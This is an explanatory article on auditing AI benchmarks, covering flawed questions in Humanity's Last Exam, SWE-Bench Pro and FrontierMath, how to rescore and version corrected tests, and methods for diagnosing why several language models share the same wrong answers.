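Removing every faulty question from a very hard benchmark could leave little of it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to save as much as possible of Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. They sorted faults by the part of the question they affect:

| Part | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 5 | Ambiguity, a false premise, missing information, faulty notation |
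| Answer | 4 | Wrong, incomplete, too vague to check, badly formatted |
| Written solution | 10 | Circular reasoning, contradictory steps, a rule used where it doesn't apply |

Only faults in the question or answer affect scores. Faults in the written solution are useful clues, but their counts are hard to interpret. For instance, the third solution category is defined as a conflict with established facts but labeled "information missing" in the statistics.

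The review had two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each part of a question, and several models made eight attempts at it. The team's experts then accepted the question only if they found its wording and answer sound. Consistent failure by strong models could trigger another review, but agreement among models did not count as proof that an answer key was right. The team's experts accepted 668 questions unchanged in the first stage.

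In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs for questions that looked fixable, and models suggested more repairs. The team's own experts chose or combined the proposals. They were told to change as little as possible and to preserve what each question was meant to test. They repaired 1,143 questions. The remaining 689 are in a separate set, with notes on why each is uncertain and what expertise is needed to resolve it.

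Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the original and corrected versions, using only questions without images. These are four of the results, where "changed questions" are those with a new wording or key:

| | All questions, original | Corrected | Changed questions, original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
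| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For each of these models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, as expected if both overall scores cover the same questions and about 26% of them changed. The 46% of questions that count as repaired must therefore include many where only the written solution was wrong. The 26% ratio also suggests that the corrected overall scores still include the uncertain questions. A score on the 1,811 accepted and repaired questions would be easier to interpret.

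Higher scores don't prove that the new keys are right. Models helped find and repair the faults, so the experts may have sometimes adopted a mistake that many models share, which would also raise scores. A better test would compare the new keys with keys from experts who never saw the models' answers.

Repairs can also change what a question asks. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects it. It asked for the expected acceptance rate if the same model does both. The original answer was slightly below 1, because graphics processors round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But the question describes a practical check, and its author may well have had the rounding in mind. Marking the question as uncertain might have been better than choosing one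 reading.

Setting uncertain questions aside also has a drawback, because it leaves the benchmark with a larger share of questions from the subjects that are easiest to check. Among the questions that failed the first stage, reviewers were unsure of the answer to roughly two thirds to three quarters of those in physics, engineering and the humanities, but they could usually decide in mathematics and biology.

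### Wrong answers that the benchmark accepts

The platinum researchers inspected only questions that at least one model had missed, and they acknowledge that their fault counts are therefore lower bounds. Reviewing only failures can also only raise a model's score, because it never catches wrong answers that were marked right. Suppose a model scores 900 out of 1,000, but 40 of the 100 answers marked wrong were correct, and 10 of the 900 marked right were wrong answers that matched a wrong key. The model's true score is 900 + 40 − 10 = 930, but reviewing only the failures would give 940.

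Reviewing only one model's failures can also distort comparisons. Suppose two models each have 40 correct answers marked wrong, 20 of them on the same questions. If reviewers check only the first model's failures, it gains 40 marks and the second gains 20, although both should gain 40. The physics audit described at the beginning chose its questions from GPT-5.6-Sol's rejected answers, so that model's 79% on the questions kept after the audit may be somewhat too high.

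Programming benchmarks sometimes accept incorrect solutions and reject correct ones. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro take tasks from the history of real software projects and use hidden tests to check a model's code. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro too.

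In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the instructions specify one space at the start of a line in a table of contents. The hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Other tests accept incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while the AI agents that OpenAI used for a parallel review put the figure at 4.1%.

The engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks to be broken, and the agents judged 200 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Models can still pass broken tasks. The best model had already passed 587 tasks (80.3%), so even if it passed all 482 that the engineers did not consider broken, it must also have passed at least 105 that they did. Tests that accept incomplete work could explain up to about 69 of these. In the others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original solution in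 training. Raising the score to allow for broken tasks would be a mistake, because the model already has credit for many of them.

To estimate how many successes are undeserved, reviewers need to check a random sample of them. In the example with 900 successes, suppose they check 200 and find 2 wrong answers. That is 1%, or about 9 of the 900, so the corrected score is 940 − 9 = 931. The 95% interval for the share of undeserved successes runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which puts the score between 908 and 939. This interval is wide, but it includes the true value of 930. Reviewing only the failures would not have revealed any undeserved successes.

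If several models are being tested, sampling from the unreviewed questions is more efficient, because once reviewers have established the right answer to a question, they can check every model's saved answer against it.

### Versions and old scores

A corrected benchmark is a different test, so it needs a new version number. The research group Epoch AI responded well to possible errors in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised to publish new scores, but only after people had checked the flags.

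The second version followed on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which leaves 338. These 147 problems are 42% of the original 350, so the review must have found further faults after the May notice. The first version is still available. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI also rescored selected notable older models. Their scores rose, and the rankings stayed broadly the same.

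How much work it takes to update an old score depends on what changed:

| Correction | What to do with older models |
|---|---|
| New answer key | Compare the saved answers with the new key |
| Better grader | Regrade every saved answer, including those to unflagged questions |
| Question removed | Delete its column from the response matrix and recalculate |
| Question reworded | Ask every model again |
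| Question marked uncertain | Report results on it separately |

Researchers can make most of these corrections with little work, but only if they kept the models' full answers and not just the marks. Rewording a question takes more work because the models have to answer it again, and some older models may no longer be available. Researchers can still compare those models with others on the questions whose wording didn't change, as long as they score all the models on the same questions.

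The list of changes should give the old and new text of each question, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. Papers should state the version next to every score and never subtract a score on one version from a score on another. For example, GPT-5.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 33.4% to 43.3% when the version changed, which would look like an improvement in the model to anyone who missed that change.

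Recalculating scores matters most on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, because faulty questions can account for most of the remaining failures. In the comparison reported by Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on the original GSM8K but the second-highest after the benchmark was revised. On Humanity's Last Exam, none of the seven models in the main comparison overtook another after the correction. They still missed more than half of the corrected questions, so real failures continued to separate their scores.

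Error categories and measures of agreement need recalculating along with the scores. In Chen's data, the correction that raised the best score by 15 points also removed most of the apparent benefit of combining models. In June, picking the best of the 67 models for each question would have beaten the best single model by 11.2 points, compared with 1.2 points using the corrected marks.

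## Working out why models share a failure

Models will still share some failures after reviewers have removed the faulty questions, but models that give the same wrong answer may have made different mistakes. Suppose a car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. It covers 120 km in three hours, so its average speed is 40 km/h. One model averages the two speeds and answers 45. Another uses the right method but miscalculates the return time as 40 minutes, and 120 km in 2 hours 40 minutes is also 45 km/h. The same kind of mistake can also give different answers. A third model, like the second, miscalculates one of the times, but it gets one hour for the outward trip and answers 60.

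The same omission can lead to different wrong answers, and different working can lead to the same wrong answer. Both happened on a problem from the 2026 AIME, which asks for the sum of all radii at which a circle centred at (4, 39) touches a certain parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. In *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B attempt the problem 32 times. Nine attempts ended in 9, four in 41 and six in 0. All 19 kept only one of the two radii. The six that ended in 0 also counted the negative of that radius, so the sum was 0 whether they had kept 9 or 41.

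Matching wrong answers are still useful evidence of a shared error. The same researchers asked a judge model whether pairs of failed attempts had the same underlying error. On 94% of 127 competition problems, the judge found a common error more often in pairs with the same wrong answer than in pairs with different ones. However, all the attempts came from one model, and the judge could see the final answers, which may have influenced its judgments.

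### Crossing answers with error categories

Combining the two tools gives more information than either does alone. For each question that two models both miss, researchers can record whether the answers match and whether raters put them in the same error category. The car problem can produce every combination:

| | Same error category | Different error categories |
|---|---|---|
| **Same wrong answer** | Both average the speeds and answer 45 | One averages the speeds, the other miscalculates a time, and both answer 45 |
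| **Different wrong answers** | Both miscalculate a time, but one answers 45 and the other 60 | One averages the speeds and answers 45, the other miscalculates a time and answers 60 |

When models give the same answer and raters assign their errors to the same category, the models most likely made the same mistake, provided that the answer key is right and the raters can apply the category reliably.

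If two models give the same answer but their errors are put in different categories, the models may have reached the same number by coincidence or chosen a plausible distractor for different reasons. The raters may also have labelled the same mistake in two ways. A group of such questions is a good reason to recheck the answer key. If the key is wrong, both models may have solved the problem correctly by different methods, and a rater who has to find an error in each solution will probably find different ones.

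When models give different wrong answers but make the same category of error, they may share a weakness that the same-wrong-answer rate misses. But a broad category such as "calculation error" also covers unrelated slips, and some matches occur by chance, as they do between raters. Someone therefore has to read the answers to see whether a match reflects a shared weakness.

If neither the answer nor the category matches, the question may simply be hard for both models.

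### Repeating the question

In a single run, two models can miss the same question by chance. If each misses it half the time, independently of the other, both will miss it in a quarter of runs. Asking the question several times shows which failures are stable and which are sampling noise.

Kim, Gu and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), where "five nines" means 99.999%. They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine word problems based on GSM8K by changing names and numbers. Three small models answered each version repeatedly, and the researchers scored the most common answer to filter out occasional errors.

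On a problem about mixing sugar and water, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 0.295% of versions wrong when its final answer was the most common of four attempts, but only 0.020% when it was the most common of sixteen, so most of its failures there were noise. On a problem about harvesting fruit, the rate fell only from 0.44% to 0.31%, so most of those failures were stable.

The stable failures clustered on particular numbers. In the sugar problem, 86% of Qwen's failures came from versions where the ratio had one cup of water, which often led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one case it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24, although it handled most other fractions well. "Calculation error" would be a fair label, but it wouldn't show how narrow the weakness is. These examples come from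 different problems, so they don't show that the two models share a weakness. To test that, researchers would have to compare which versions of the same problem each model fails.

Taking the most common answer can also hide a recurring mistake. One question asked what percentage 319 feet is of 1,276 feet, which is exactly 25. In its first seven attempts, Qwen answered 25 three times and otherwise gave 24.75, 24.7, 24.73 and 24.72. The most common answer is correct, even though the model got the same division wrong in four of the seven attempts. Researchers should therefore look at all the answers as well as the most common one.

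Each repeat needs its own random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Ali found that when a run used the same seed for every question, a model tended to get groups of questions right or wrong together just because they shared a seed.

The number of repeats matters too. A model that fails a question 70% of the time will fail six attempts in a row about 12% of the time, so six failures don't prove that it can never succeed. Reasoning may also make failures look more stable. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning in the same model cut the number of distinct answers on MATH-500 from 522 to 339. A fair comparison of how stable two models' failures are should account for whether each model had reasoning turned on.

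### Rewording the question

A stable failure may come from a missing ability or from something particular to one version of the question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark that helps separate the two. It has 136 families of simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each family contains four prompts that need the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or image layout. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times.

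The models seldom failed most of the prompts in a family, although a model that lacked the skill should do so. Each of the top 12 models had failures on only one prompt in 61% to 85% of the families where it had any, and solved the other three prompts in all six attempts. A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely to fail the others.

Different models did tend to fail the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed prompt accounted for 61% of failed attempts on average. If each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt, the figure would have been 43%. (It would be higher than 25% because the most-failed prompt is identified afterwards.)

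In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Those 15 failed 78 of their 90 attempts at it, so the failure was also consistent across repeated attempts. On the family's other three prompts, all 18 models together failed only 11 of 324 attempts.

These models can evidently do this kind of task, so a general lack of spatial ability is a poor explanation. The wording could be to blame, but variants in this benchmark can change the picture as well as the text, and one arrangement of objects may be harder to see than another. A judge model classified 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark as errors of visual perception. The variant could also have a fault that reviewers missed, although the family passed a manual check.

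To find the cause, a researcher could change one feature of the failed variant at a time until the models succeed, then add the original feature to one of the easy prompts. If the models fail that prompt, the feature is very probably responsible. If they still solve it, the feature matters only in combination with something else.

The pattern may not hold for harder benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a test panel had failed, and only families whose original prompt at least three out of four people could solve. On research-level problems, where models may lack a method, they could well fail whole families of prompts.

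Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. The two answers agreed in 11,401 comparisons, and both were wrong in 225 of those (2%). English phrasing is unlikely to explain these errors, since they also occurred in another language. They were concentrated on hard questions, so many may reflect difficulty rather than a particular misunderstanding.

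### Reading the wrong answer

A shared wrong answer sometimes suggests the mistake behind it. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a pathfinding puzzle as an image, then asked what would happen if the scene changed. Only GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly. Six of the nine wrong answers were "stay the same", the answer a model would give if it ignored the change. The researchers rightly warn against counting these as six independent errors.

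It is plausible that the models ignored the change, but they may instead have considered it and wrongly decided that it made no difference, or they may have guessed. On what-if questions like this one, always giving the most common answer for each type of puzzle would be right 41% of the time, so that answer can be a reasonable guess. The prompt asked for only the answer, so there is little working to check. One of the nine models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrote a long derivation anyway and ran out of space, but the conclusion it had reached by then was also wrong.

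A better test would use several changes to the same scene, some that affect the answer and some that don't. A model that ignores changes should answer "stay the same" every time. Researchers could also have the model describe the altered scene before answering. Jawaid and colleagues already use five questions about each image, starting with simple observation. For a stack of blocks, the first question is how many blocks there are, and the last is whether the stack would be stable without the top one. A model that miscounts the blocks may fail the last question because it misread the picture.

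The safest approach is to write down the answer that each suspected mistake would produce before looking at the models' answers. Inferring the mistake from a wrong answer is riskier, especially for a judge model. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) examined what happens when a model has to write reasoning that leads to a given wrong answer. In one case the model correctly reached 18, then changed the calculation for no reason to get 36. In another it correctly reached 10, then subtracted something to get 4. A judge that sees only the final answer could invent an equally artificial explanation, so it should also see the model's working whenever there is any.

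### Which causes the tests can separate

Several causes could lie behind a shared failure, and more than one may apply:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | Rewrite the question so that it has only one reading | The models now answer correctly |
| Tempting distractor | Remove the options, or replace that one | The common wrong answer disappears |
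| Preference for an answer letter | Rotate the options | The wrong choices follow the letter |
| Common training data | Train matched models with and without the suspected material | Only the models that saw it fail |
| Common training method | Test one model before and after a stage of training | The failure appears only afterwards |

Anyone who can query the models can run the first three tests. Removing the answer options is particularly informative because, if the models still write the same wrong answer, the distractor only matched a mistake they were already making.

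The last two tests usually require control over training, which outside researchers don't have for commercial models. A weaker test for training data is to alter a detail of a famous puzzle and see whether models still give the original answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a judge model classified 8% of wrong attempts as answering the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise. This fits with models remembering the original, but they could also overlook a changed detail for other reasons.

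Similarity between related models doesn't identify the cause either. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. One model extends the language-only Llama line to images, so a common origin is a good explanation. But the two share architecture, data and training, and the 97% figure doesn't show which of these caused the agreement. Ali found a weaker link between near-duplicate models but didn't test whether common training data caused it, so that result has the same limit.

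*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) does not determine why all four of its models missed the same six of 46 GPQA questions. It lists biases from training, shared misconceptions and flawed questions as possible reasons. For most failures that commercial models share, explanations based on training data or methods are still conjecture.

A comparison is more convincing when it changes only one thing. Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their data, later training and size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* avoided this by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. This isolates the effect of reasoning but doesn't measure the effect of the training that made it possible.

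Before attributing a shared failure to training, it makes sense to check simpler explanations. In Liu (2026), *LLMs as a Jury*, four models all gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 3.0% of GPQA questions. Liu argues that multiple choice with ten options forces wrong answers to coincide, but GPQA has only four options, which should force more coincidences. The four models' most common answer was right on only 45.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions, whereas the seven models in Wang and colleagues' audit averaged 86.1%. With a gap this large, I would look for run failures and extraction errors first.

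### A diagnosis from start to finish

In an invented example that combines these steps, models K, L and M each answer 200 free-response questions. The grader marks 50 of K's answers wrong, 55 of L's and 65 of M's, for a total of 170 out of 600.

1. **Run failures.** Thirty of the 170 outputs stopped early or had no answer that the program could read. The researchers raise the token limit, improve the extraction and rerun these outputs. Twenty turn out right, six turn out wrong and four never finish. The six wrong answers stay in the analysis, so 24 failures count as run failures and 146 remain. All three models miss 18 questions, two models miss 22, and one model misses 48.

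2. **Faulty questions.** The researchers flag the 18 questions that all three models missed and 13 others on which two models gave the same wrong answer. Reviewers find faults in nine of these 31. They also check 30 of the 169 unflagged questions and find one that is ambiguous. The researchers remove all ten questions, which account for 26 failures, and 120 remain. At the rate in the sample, about five more faulty questions may be hidden among the unreviewed ones.

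3. **Repetition.** Each model answers its missed questions ten more times. In 84 of the 120 cases it fails at least eight times, which the researchers had decided in advance to call stable. The other 36 are mostly noise. At least two models fail stably on 22 questions, with 51 failures between them, and the other 33 stable failures each belong to one model. Repeating only the failures can't reveal right answers that were lucky.

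4. **Answers and categories.** Two people label the 51 failures without knowing which model wrote them, and settle their disagreements. The 22 questions divide as follows:

| | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| **Same wrong answer** | 11 questions | 2 questions |
| **Different wrong answers** | 4 questions | 5 questions |

5. **Reading.** On the 11 questions where both match, the working shows the same mistake each time. Of the four with different answers in the same category, three involve unrelated slips. On the fourth, all three models round too early. That makes 12 questions with a common mistake, and they account for 30 failures.

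6. **Rewording.** The researchers write three new versions of each of the 12 questions. On five, the models solve every new version, so the trouble lay in some detail of the original. On the other seven, the mistake keeps returning. Six of those seven give a number early and correct it later, and the models use the early number. When the researchers put the corrected number first, the models solve five of the six.

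The 170 failures then divide like this:

| | K | L | M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run failures | 4 | 5 | 15 | 24 |
| Faulty questions | 8 | 9 | 9 | 26 |
| Shared failures | 10 | 9 | 11 | 30 |
| Idiosyncratic failures | 28 | 32 | 30 | 90 |
| **Marked wrong** | **50** | **55** | **65** | **170** |

The idiosyncratic failures include the 36 unstable ones and 21 on questions that other models also missed by making different mistakes. M had 15 more failures than K, but most of that gap came from outputs that were cut off or unreadable. Without these run failures and the faulty questions, M had 41 failures and K had 38.

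The models also share a tendency to keep using the original number when a question includes a correction. The rewording test supports this directly, although it covered only six questions. It doesn't show whether the tendency comes from their training data, their training methods or something else.
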